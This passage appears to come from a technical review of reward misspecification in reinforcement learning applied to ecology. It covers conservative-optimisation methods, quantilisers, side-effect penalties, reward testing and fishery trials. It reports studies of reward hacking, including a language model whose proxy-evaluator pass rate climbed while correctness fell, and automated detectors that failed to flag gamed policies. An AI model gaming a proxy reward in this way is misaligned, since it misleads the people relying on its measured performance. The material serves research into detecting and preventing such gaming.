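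Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, four of which appear below. The figures are median true returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with ORPO penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
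| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Adding the penalty gave better results than the reference policy in every case, whereas training on the proxy alone gave worse ones. For traffic and insulin, the penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 per cent, and the best variant reached 21 per cent. The proxy in that task left out the political damage from lockdowns. A penalty can rule out extreme behaviour, but it adds no information about a missing goal. Penalising only differences in actions gave no improvement over the reference policy in either the insulin or the pandemic task.

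These figures flatter the method, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A fishery manager who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and propose training against the worst true reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. Their version of the guarantee, with both rewards scaled as above, is:

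$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

Algebra shows that the two lower bounds rise above zero at the same point, so the newer method doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements, but it changes which policy training prefers. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, Liu and colleagues scored the trained policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels. Over most of the range of correlation levels, their policies' scores had a higher average and varied less than those of ORPO's policies.

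They also found that policies trained with the original ORPO still visited some states that the reference policy rarely or never reached. The guarantee doesn't apply to such states, because the correlation there could be anything. The policies visited these states because the second network was trained too little, and training it longer greatly reduced the problem.

A further version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and reports the weights under which the policy does worst. For a fishery, these might be weights that place a high value on small fish. But this version's advantage shrank when the true reward contained features missing from training. An ecologist who hasn't measured the seabed would be in this situation.

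To use any of these methods, an ecologist needs a reference policy that can run in the simulator, and an estimate of $r$. Thirty years of quotas are too little data to train the second network, so somebody would have to write the old decision rule as code. To estimate $r$, a panel of specialists could score a sample of past seasons on everything they care about, including the seabed, and compare those scores with the proxy's.

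Choosing the reference policy is harder. In the Argentine hake comparison, using the real fleet's record as the reference would have penalised the learned policy for closing the declining fishery. A cautious harvest rule written by ecologists would be a better reference there, although its real effects would be less well known.

A trusted policy can also help people find faults in the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people compare runs of a policy trained on the proxy reward with runs of a safe reference policy. The software then lowers the reward only for steps that the proxy had scored too highly, and repeats the cycle. The method relies on people recognising damage in simulated runs, so it wouldn't catch seabed damage that the simulator doesn't show.

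### Sampling from the best past decisions

A quantiliser chooses at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015. It works as follows:

1. Collect a base distribution, which is a set of options and how often a trusted decision-maker would choose each.
2. Rank the options by their proxy score.
3. Keep the best fraction $q$.
4. Choose one at random, in proportion to the original frequencies.

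If $q$ is 1, this imitates past managers. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary maximising among the options past managers might have chosen. Many past quotas may be identical, so ties at the cut-off are likely. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the method so that tied options keep their original proportions.

The guarantee follows from step 3. Discarding all but a fraction $q$ of the options makes each remaining option at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Expected harm can therefore rise by at most the same factor, whatever the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of $q = 0.1$, where expected harm is at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution.

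In a hypothetical fishery, past managers were equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, two of which would cause a collapse. Choosing a plan at random carries a 0.2 per cent risk of collapse. If the two bad plans have the highest catches, a maximiser will certainly choose one of them. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ chooses at random from the 100 plans with the highest catches, so its risk is 2 per cent. The table assumes that the plans' catches are spread evenly between 0 and 100 tonnes.

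| $q$ | Average catch (tonnes) | Highest possible risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 20% |
| 0.002 | 99.9 | 100% |

Lowering $q$ below 0.1 would add only the last few tonnes of catch but most of the risk, so there is little reason to do so in this fishery.

The bound is useless if past management was destructive. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 plans would cause a collapse, and these are again the plans with the largest catches. All of the best 100 plans then lead to collapse, so the quantiliser raises the risk to 100 per cent, from the 30 per cent that simple imitation would carry. This could easily happen in a fishery that has been overfished for decades, because overfishing often produces the largest catches in the short run.

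Historical records are also too short to prove that past management was safe. An agency facing a 5 per cent annual risk of collapse would still have about a one in five chance of going 30 years without one. The bound at $q = 0.1$ would then be 50 per cent a year, despite the record showing no collapse. A figure as low as 0.2 per cent would have to come from a simulator, and would be only as reliable as the simulator's biological assumptions.

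*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. *When to use quantilization* offers a partial justification for using people's past decisions, on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. But managers often repeat mistakes without recording them. For example, the crews of a fleet that has trawled the same ground for fifty years may not know what the seabed used to look like.

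Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, set out what the guarantee requires. Let $U$ be the proxy score and $I$ the value of everything it leaves out. If past decisions had an average $I$ no worse than $-k$, and $I$ can never exceed $c$, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true score}] \ge \mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

The last term matters in ecology because a reward can omit benefits as well as harms. Farmers who maintain old hedges may help pollinators that nobody counts. If farms with hedges have lower yields, a quantiliser that ranks farms by yield will discard them. With $q = 0.1$, each possible unit of uncounted benefit lowers the guaranteed score by 9 units. Carey showed that when omitted benefits have no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from imitation or, if omitted harms have a limit, possibly from maximising.

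Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks, using people's recorded attempts as the base distribution. In one, the software controls a one-legged hopping robot, and the proxy is how far the robot leans forward. A maximiser made it lean forward and fall over. Quantilisers did better than the maximiser on the true score in all three tasks. With $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, where it had 3,835 recorded attempts, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. An ecological test should therefore compare quantilisers with an imitation of current management as well as with a maximiser.

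Quantilising also gives weaker protection when decisions are repeated. If a manager quantilises each of ten yearly quotas separately with $q = 0.1$, some ten-year sequences can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as they were under past management. A bad year that the old managers would have followed with a cautious one may now be followed by nine more bad years. Quantilising whole ten-year plans limits the factor to 10, but it requires a base distribution of ten-year plans.

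*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for policies, in which the unknown harm is a penalty that adds up over the steps of a run. The computation takes polynomial time, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The method requires a finite list of states and actions, and it doesn't suit harms that depend on a whole sequence of decisions, such as a species dying out after five bad years in a row, unless the state records the sequence.

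### Treating the reward as uncertain

A designer writes a reward with particular conditions in mind, so it may be unreliable in other conditions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a method that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as a complete statement of it.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for planting trees, using a simulator that contains only farmland and grassland. The real region also has peatland, where drainage for planting can release a lot of carbon. The written reward gives 1 point for every hectare planted, whatever the habitat. Inverse reward design would proceed as follows:

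1. List possible true rewards, with a separate value for planting each habitat type.
2. For each one, work out how well the written reward performs in the original simulator.
3. Raise the probability of the true rewards under which the designer's choice makes sense.
4. In the real region, choose a plan that does well across the rewards that are still plausible, often by maximising the worst case.

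Steps 2 and 3 use Bayes' rule. If $w$ is a possible true reward and $\tilde{w}$ the written one, then:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta J_w(\pi_{\tilde{w}})}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $J_w(\pi_{\tilde{w}})$ is the return of a policy trained on the written reward, evaluated under $w$ in the original simulator. The parameter $\beta$ measures how carefully the designer chose the reward, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

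The simulator contains no peat, so changing the value of peat doesn't change any of these returns. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about peat, and the software's uncertainty about it doesn't change. Suppose the candidate values for planting a hectare of peat are 1, 0 and −10 points. One plan covers 100 hectares, 20 of them peat, and another covers 90 hectares with no peat.

| Value of planting a hectare of peat | 100-hectare plan | 90-hectare plan |
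|---|---|---|
| 1 (as written) | 100 | 90 |
| 0 | 80 | 90 |
| −10 | −120 | 90 |

A maximiser of the written reward chooses the first plan, while a worst-case rule chooses the second, which earns 10 fewer points if planting on peat turns out to be harmless.

The original experiments used a grid world in which lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. Agents that took the reward literally could cross the lava, while those that treated the reward as uncertain generally went round it.

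The method depends on the software detecting that a habitat is new. If the satellite map classifies peat as grassland, the software will apply the value of grassland and make no allowance for uncertainty. An ecological user would therefore have to supply a detailed list of features, including some that never appear in the simulator, and a range of plausible values for each. A wide range can make the policy avoid everything unfamiliar, including a rare habitat that badly needs restoring. The user also needs a safe fallback, because a worst-case rule helps little if every possible plan involves peat.

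Another approach lowers the reward where estimates disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), several networks estimate the long-term value of each action, and several annotators rate its reward. The policy gives less weight to actions on which the networks or the annotators disagree among themselves.

A simple version would subtract one standard deviation from the average estimate. If the models' estimates for a moderate quota are close together, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it scores 9.5. A large quota with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 8, so the moderate quota ranks higher.

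Singha compared the method with nine others and reports that it reduced cases of gaming by up to 93.6 per cent in small grid worlds. It also kept safety violations close to zero with 10 to 30 per cent noise in the ratings. But the tests used three simulated annotators, and the method assumes that a reward is more wrong where disagreement is greater.

That assumption is doubtful for a goal that every model and annotator leaves out. If all the models predict catch and none predicts seabed damage, their predictions can match closely for a quota that destroys the seabed. Five fish biologists might also agree on that quota because none of them considered the seabed. An ecologist using this method should choose annotators with different specialisms, and models that differ in the biology they represent, not only in their random starting values.

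### Penalising side effects

Side-effect penalties discourage a policy from changing things that its task doesn't require it to change. The training reward becomes:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \beta\, D$$

Here $D$ measures impact and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $\beta$ is too low, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too high, the best policy is to do nothing.

**Relative reachability**, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), measures impact by lost possibilities. The software compares the current state with a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. It then averages, over all possible states $x$, how much harder each has become to reach:

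$$D = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; \rho(s_{\text{base}}, x) - \rho(s, x)\big)$$

The reachability $\rho(s,x)$ ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 if $x$ cannot be reached from $s$. The penalty is small for damage that managers can easily reverse and larger for permanent damage.

This protects species from extinction, but it also penalises some of the best-known successes in conservation. For example, an island that may or may not have rats, and may or may not have seabirds, has four possible states. If it has both now and all four states are reachable, eradicating the rats for good makes two of the four unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Losing the seabirds for good incurs the same penalty for the same reason. Distinguishing the two outcomes requires someone to judge that rats don't belong there.

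**Attainable utility preservation**, from Turner and colleagues, looks at how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of additional rewards, which can even be random, and the software learns the best return $Q_i$ available for each. The penalty compares an action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$D = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

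An ecologist could use other species' population sizes as the additional rewards. A drainage plan that halved the largest heron population the site could support would then be penalised, even if the main reward counted only crops. The original version uses the absolute value of each change, so it would also penalise a plan that doubled that maximum. Penalising only losses would suit restoration better.

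Vamplew and colleagues (2021) designed low-impact agents that keep impact as a separate goal instead of subtracting it from the main reward. A potential function $\Phi(s)$ gives the distance between the current state and the starting one, and the impact score for each step is the change in that distance. Without discounting, the scores over a run add up to:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

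The penalty therefore counts only the change that remains at the end. A work crew could drive heavy machinery across a meadow and receive no penalty if it restored the meadow afterwards. The policy then combines task and impact using non-linear rules, such as thresholds like those in the section on minimum levels. Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy estimates can disrupt these rules, because a small error near a threshold can change which action the agent prefers.

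All three methods need a baseline, and choosing one is unusually difficult for ecosystems because they change by themselves. On the abandoned English farm described earlier, scrub and woodland returned over 33 years. If the baseline were the site's starting state, a policy could reduce its penalty by cutting the trees down. If the baseline were what would have happened without intervention, the regrowth would carry no penalty, but the simulator would have to predict 33 years of it correctly.

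A no-intervention baseline creates another problem when a project is meant to change the system. Suppose a policy earns its reward for raising the water level in a drained marsh. It can then reduce its side-effect penalty by draining the marsh again, because the marsh would have stayed dry without the policy. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. To prevent it, they compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the marsh is wet, the baseline is a wet marsh, so draining it counts as an impact.

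The stepwise baseline still penalises the first flooding. The designer can exempt the project's intended changes, such as the higher water level and the return of reeds. But restoration has many indirect effects, and some are welcome. If the reeds attract otters and the designer hasn't exempted otters, the penalty will favour keeping the reeds sparse.

Side-effect penalties also cover only what the simulator represents. If the simulator omits the seabed, a policy isn't penalised for damaging it. A policy that stays close to careful past practice may still protect the seabed, provided the simulator includes the type of fishing gear used and past managers avoided the harmful types.

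### Aiming for an acceptable range

A last group of methods avoids maximisation altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes software that accepts any result within a stated set, called an aspiration. Under the target rewards described in the section on minimum levels, a policy that maximises closeness to the target can still go to great lengths to remove a tiny deviation, whereas a policy with an aspiration gains nothing from getting closer to the middle of the set.

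The procedure is:

1. The user names $d$ quantities and the range of expected totals that would be acceptable.
2. The software finds $d+1$ reference policies whose results enclose at least part of that range.
3. In each state, it chooses among actions, at random if necessary, so that the expected totals stay within the range.
4. After seeing what happens, it works out what the rest of the run must achieve, and repeats step 3.

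With two quantities, the results of the three reference policies form a triangle, and the software can reach any point inside it. The corners could be the three coastal fishery plans from the first section, which yield 900 tonnes and 2,000 seabird pairs, 700 tonnes and 3,500 pairs, and 650 tonnes and 3,000 pairs. If the user asks for about 750 tonnes and 3,000 pairs, the software can match those amounts on average by following the plans with probabilities of 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. A mixture of only the first two plans could yield 767 tonnes with the same number of birds, so the user gives up 17 tonnes, or about 2 per cent.

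In return, many policies are acceptable, and the software can use other criteria to choose among them. A fishery designer might prefer policies that change quotas little from year to year, or policies close to current practice. Dima and colleagues discuss several general criteria meant to make behaviour more conservative, but describe them as heuristics and do not guarantee that they prevent unforeseen harm.

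The guarantee covers only expected totals. In the example, each run ends with the results of one of the three plans, so the method has the same weakness as the coin toss between carbon and biodiversity. The method also requires a correct model with a finite number of states, no uncertainty about the current state, and no return to an earlier state. Adding the year to the state meets the last condition. The other conditions are harder to meet in a fishery, where a survey gives only a rough estimate of the stock.

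The user has to supply the acceptable range. A modest range gives some protection because extreme tricks bring no extra benefit, but it does not rule them out. If a policy can reach 750 tonnes as easily with harmful gear as with harmless gear, the aspiration does not favour the harmless gear.

### Costs and ecological trials

The methods ask users for different things and fail in different ways, so the available data may decide which one is practical.

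| Method | What the user supplies | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | A trusted policy and its correlation with the true goal | Improvements far from current practice | The trusted policy is harmful |
| Quantiliser | A large set of past or simulated plans | The highest-scoring plans | Harmful plans are common |
| Uncertain reward | A list of features and their possible values, or varied models and annotators | Gains from unfamiliar options | Nothing registers the new situation |
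| Side-effect penalty | A baseline and a penalty strength | Some intended changes | The simulator leaves out the affected species or habitat |
| Aspiration | An acceptable range and a full model | Results better than the range | Harmful policies also reach the range |

The measured loss from staying close to a reference policy was about 15 per cent of the possible improvement in the traffic and insulin tasks, but almost 90 per cent in the pandemic task. The quantiliser's loss of 5 tonnes in 100 and the aspiration's loss of 17 tonnes come from invented fisheries, so they show only how to calculate the loss.

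*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, expects that making systems optimise less strongly would significantly reduce performance, because the restriction applies to good plans as well as bad ones. It doesn't expect the benefits to justify that loss. This judgement is about very capable general-purpose AI, and a fishery manager may find the loss easier to accept. The simulated walleye survey had an error of about 10 per cent, so a policy that gains the last 5 per cent of the catch may be fitted to noise.

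The experiments in this section used traffic, pandemics, insulin, language models, robots and games. The closest to ecology is the tomato grid, in which a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The CAPTAIN and fishing-quota studies described earlier used none of these five protections. Their simulators would be suitable for testing them, since a researcher can leave one species out of the reward and measure what happens to it.

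## Testing a reward before use and monitoring it afterwards

Designers can find some faults in a reward before a policy sets a real quota by testing it in a simulator, which tracks every species in it, including those the reward ignores. The first check requires no training: the designer describes a few complete outcomes, asks ecologists and the people who would live with the results to rank them, and compares their ranking with the one the reward produces.

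### Ranking sample outcomes

Suppose a coastal fishery's reward gives 1 point for each tonne of average yearly catch and 0.2 points for each breeding pair of seabirds. A panel ranks five invented outcomes, best first:

| Panel's rank | Catch (tonnes) | Breeding pairs | Seabed intact | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 3,500 | 80% | 1,400 |
| 2 | 800 | 2,500 | 75% | 1,300 |
| 3 | 900 | 3,000 | 20% | 1,500 |
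| 4 | 600 | 2,500 | 80% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |

Five outcomes make ten pairs. The panel and the reward agree on eight and disagree on two, so the Kendall correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Both disagreements involve the panel's third choice, which has the largest catch and the most damaged seabed. Changing the weights can't fix this, because that outcome has more fish and more birds than the panel's second choice. The reward needs a seabed term or a limit on fishing gear.

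Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a metric, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which also allows for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the people rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the people's judgement. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the true reward. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the score. Certain extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning also leave it unchanged, provided that the runs have no fixed end and both outcomes in each pair start from the same state. A panel should therefore compare different futures for the same landscape.

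The outcomes can include gambles. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car scores 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, although most people would rather the car stayed parked. A fishery panel could likewise compare a modest, certain catch with a larger one that carries a 10 per cent chance of collapse.

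People can't rank hundreds of outcomes, but a small sample may be enough. In one small test world, scores from 12 runs correlated strongly with scores from 1,200. The runs have to differ, because if no sampled outcome includes a damaged seabed, the reward's ranking can have a correlation of 1 with people's ranking even when the reward mishandles seabed damage. Muslimani and colleagues obtained varied runs by partly training agents on several different rewards and sampling their behaviour.

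### How experts get rewards wrong

Panels should also rank whole runs instead of single years, for a reason found in a study of practitioners. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a simple task, in which an agent on a small grid has to avoid hunger but can eat only after it has drunk. Of the 30 rewards, 16 failed to encode the task: in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under the reward avoided hunger less well than it should have.

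The usual cause was that participants judged how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative scores for the other two situations. The agent does best under these seemingly sensible scores by standing at the water and drinking forever. About 83 per cent of participants reasoned this way at some point, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

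The same mistake is easy to make with a polluted lake. Suppose a restored lake earns 1 point a year, a half-restored lake 0.3, and a lake closed for works −1. Full restoration takes 12 years of works. Over 30 years, restoring the lake earns $-12 + 18 = 6$ points and leaving it half-restored earns 9. Asking a panel to rank the two 30-year histories could expose the problem, but asking it to rank only the three conditions would not, because its ranking would match the reward's exactly.

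Testing in one easy case hid many of the errors. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards worked, but only 47 per cent still worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. An ecological reward also needs testing under varied conditions, such as with a depleted stock as well as a healthy one.

Booth and colleagues also found that people tuned their rewards to a particular algorithm. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose definition of overfitting, since the discarded reward only had to do better with one of the three. A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, first with a discount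 factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. A designer who changes the discount factor or the algorithm therefore has to test the reward again.

Most participants were students working quickly on a toy problem, so the failure rates may not apply to a fisheries agency with months to do the work. But the agency's task would also be much harder, and mistakes would be less obvious.

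### Tools for writing and checking the formula

Two small experiments suggest that showing designers the alignment score helps them. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the same food-and-water task. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93 per cent when they also saw the scores. The expert ranking behind the scores came from the task's own performance measure, so the study did not require a reliable ranking from people, which is harder to get.

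In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then used a person's judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on their rewards reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the practitioners had seen the score, and in 20 per cent when they hadn't. The second group had only five people, and the reported spread implies that one person's reward nearly always worked while the other four people's rewards nearly always failed. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights an average of 44 times.

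Ecologists may want to collect preferences before they have a simulator that can produce sample runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose a way to do this:

1. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and agree on a few measurable quantities, each with a plausible range.
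2. The software invents outcomes by picking a value for each quantity at random from its range.
3. It selects a pair of outcomes on which the rewards still under consideration disagree, usually differing in no more than two quantities, and asks which is better.
4. It uses the answers to fit the weights, and repeats from step 2.

For a fishery, one question might be whether 800 tonnes of fish and 2,500 seabird pairs are better than 650 tonnes and 3,200 pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulators of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and traffic, with a language model answering the questions from a written brief. On one insulin reward, the method had an alignment score of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same brief. On one traffic reward, however, the method scored close to zero, while direct writing scored 0.27. A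 more detailed brief didn't reliably improve direct writing, which scored only 0.21 on the same insulin reward when the brief described the true formula at length.

No people have answered the questions yet. The tests with simulated preferences used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, far more than a fishing community would tolerate, and some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible. The questions will also leave out the seabed if it is missing from both language models' output and from the data. For now, the method seems most useful for drafting questions that a real panel then corrects.

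A designer can test a reward for known loopholes by writing policies that exploit them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) uses the term "pre-gaming" for imagining, before a measure is adopted, how someone could cheat it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, recommends running such cheats as scripts. For a reserve planner, one script could buy only the cheapest remote land. If it scores higher than a plan ecologists consider good, the designer knows before training starts that the reward is flawed.

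### Watching measures that the reward leaves out

Training is meant to raise the total reward, so a rising total is weak evidence that the policy is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises plotting each reward term separately, alongside measures that the reward doesn't contain, and looking closely at the runs with the highest scores. For the fishery, the measures outside the reward might be the age of the fish, the area of intact seabed and the number of years the fishery stays open. A designer should worry when the reward keeps rising while one of these measures falls.

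*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports an example from training a language model. One evaluator supplied the reward, and a second, which wasn't used in training, checked whether the answers were correct. The share of answers passing the first evaluator climbed to 86 per cent. The share passing the second peaked at 49 per cent near step 100, then fell to 12 per cent. Sustained gaming began at about step 164, some 60 steps after the second evaluator's pass rate started to fall.

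Judging that point by eye from a noisy graph invites argument. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates it with two measurements. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward over the $N_t$ outputs sampled at step $t$:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{proxy}}(t,i) - J_{\text{clean}}(t,i)\big)$$

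The second is the share of high-scoring outputs that use a known shortcut. Gaming begins at the first step where smoothed versions of both measures exceed their thresholds. A fishery designer could replace the clean reward with a panel's score on the same scale as the reward, and use the share of high-catch runs with damaging gear as the shortcut measure. The method can identify when gaming begins only for shortcuts that someone has already thought to count.

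Held-out measures lose their value if designers keep using them to choose between policies. Someone who trains 200 policies and keeps the one with the best seabed condition has in effect added the seabed to the objective. This may benefit the seabed, but its condition is no longer an independent check on the policy. It helps to keep two sets of held-out measures, one for deciding when to stop training and another that nobody looks at until the final test.

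Stopping training early also protects against gaming. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a rule that halts training before the true return could start to fall. The rule needs an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. It prevented the fall in every test, but the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 per cent, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

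### Sudden changes as agents improve

A held-out measure can also look fine throughout one training run and then collapse after an upgrade to a larger agent. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first systematic study of this. It trained agents of different sizes on the nine faulty proxies mentioned earlier, in simulators of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game. In the five cases where agents gamed the proxy, larger agents did worse on the true reward. In four of them, the drop was sudden because the larger agent had found a different kind of strategy.

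Whether a proxy caused harm seemed to depend on its kind of fault. One of the four proxies with the right goals but the wrong weights caused harm, compared with three of the four that left out a goal or replaced it with a different measure. The ninth, which measured traffic speed on only part of the road network, also caused harm. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest checking for missing and substituted goals before refining the weights.

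Pan and colleagues also found gaming where the proxy and true reward had a strong positive correlation, so a high correlation over ordinary runs is not enough to show that a reward is safe to use. They then tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but the detectors were unreliable. Given one bad and one acceptable policy, they gave the bad one the higher alarm score between 45 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the task and the detector. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

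Later researchers used some of the same simulators to develop the penalties described in the previous section, and more recently researchers have tried to predict when gaming will take over. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the amount of gaming before training doesn't determine when that happens. A policy that seldom games at first may discover an exploit and come to rely on it much sooner than one that games more at first. The timing can also vary widely for the same initial policy under different training settings.

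An ecological team can test a reward by training several sizes of network for several lengths of time. If the held-out measures get worse as the network grows, the reward is probably faulty, even if the policy the team plans to use still looks good. Finding no such decline is reassuring only for the network sizes and training times tested, so the team needs to test again with every upgrade.

### Trials in other ecological models

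All these checks can succeed even if the simulator's biology is wrong. Before using the finished policy, a team should run it in models it was not trained on and compare its results with those of rules simple enough to write on a card.

The first section's fish stock, with $K = 10$ and $r = 0.4$, shows what such a trial can reveal. Suppose a learned policy amounts to taking 20 per cent of the surveyed stock each year. The simple alternatives are taking 10 per cent, or a fixed 0.75 units. Starting from a stock of 5 and ignoring random variation, they eventually lead to the following results:

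| Ecological model | Learned: 20% of survey | Simple: 10% of survey | Simple: fixed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Stock 5, catch 1 | Stock 7.5, catch 0.75 | Stock 7.5, catch 0.75 |
| Survey reads 50% too high | Stock 2.5, catch 0.75 | Stock 6.25, catch 0.94 | Stock 7.5, catch 0.75 |
| Growth rate is half as high | Stock shrinks towards zero | Stock 5, catch 0.5 | Collapse |
| Both errors | Stock shrinks towards zero | Stock 2.5, catch 0.38 | Collapse |

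The learned policy has the highest catch in the model it was trained in, but a lower catch than the 10 per cent rule in the other three. A manager who is unsure of the growth rate should prefer the 10 per cent rule, although its catch is a quarter lower if the training model is right.

Fisheries scientists call this kind of trial "management strategy evaluation". It tests the whole loop of surveying, calculating a quota, fishing and surveying again, so an error in one year can affect the next. Managers first say what they want, such as a steady catch and a low risk of collapse. Scientists then build models that cover the main uncertainties, generate imperfect survey data from each, and use each candidate rule to set quotas from those data alone. The managers choose a rule after seeing how it performs across the models.

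The International Whaling Commission's scientists were pioneers of the method. Earlier attempts to set whale quotas had led to long disputes over how many whales there were and how fast they bred. In the late 1980s, the Commission's Scientific Committee began comparing five rival procedures in simulations that lasted 100 years. The trials included biased surveys, false catch records, and habitats that changed over time. The winning procedure needs only past catches and estimates of abundance with their margins of error. It allows no catch from a stock it estimates to be below 54 per cent of its size before whaling.

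The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never set a commercial quota with it, because its moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force. Norway, which objected to the moratorium, uses a version for its minke whale quotas. The evidence for the procedure is therefore mainly that it withstood simulated errors. Its developers also had an advantage over anyone testing a neural network, because they could read the rule and work out why it failed a trial.

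Keeping test models separate from training is more important with reinforcement learning. If developers see a policy fail in a test model, add that model to training and try again, they can no longer use it to test the policy. An outside group could hold a few models back and report only whether the final policy did better than the simple rules.

### Measuring impact in the field

A policy that passes these tests must still be checked for real-world benefit. Pressey, Visconti and Ferraro (2015), in *Making parks make a difference*, argue that conservation policy and practice pay too little attention to impact, the gain over what would otherwise have happened. They note that impact evaluations are well established in medicine and development aid but rare in conservation. O'Garra, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting among counterfactual methods to evaluate conservation interventions*,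 still describe a large gap between the available methods and their use.

Better comparisons can change estimates of how well conservation works. Mongabay's *Conservation programs must embrace causal evidence when evaluating impact* (2026) reports that in 2008 Kwaw Andam and colleagues found protected areas less effective at reducing deforestation than earlier research had claimed. A raw comparison between reserves and other land can overstate the reserves' effect by counting forest that nobody was going to clear as saved.

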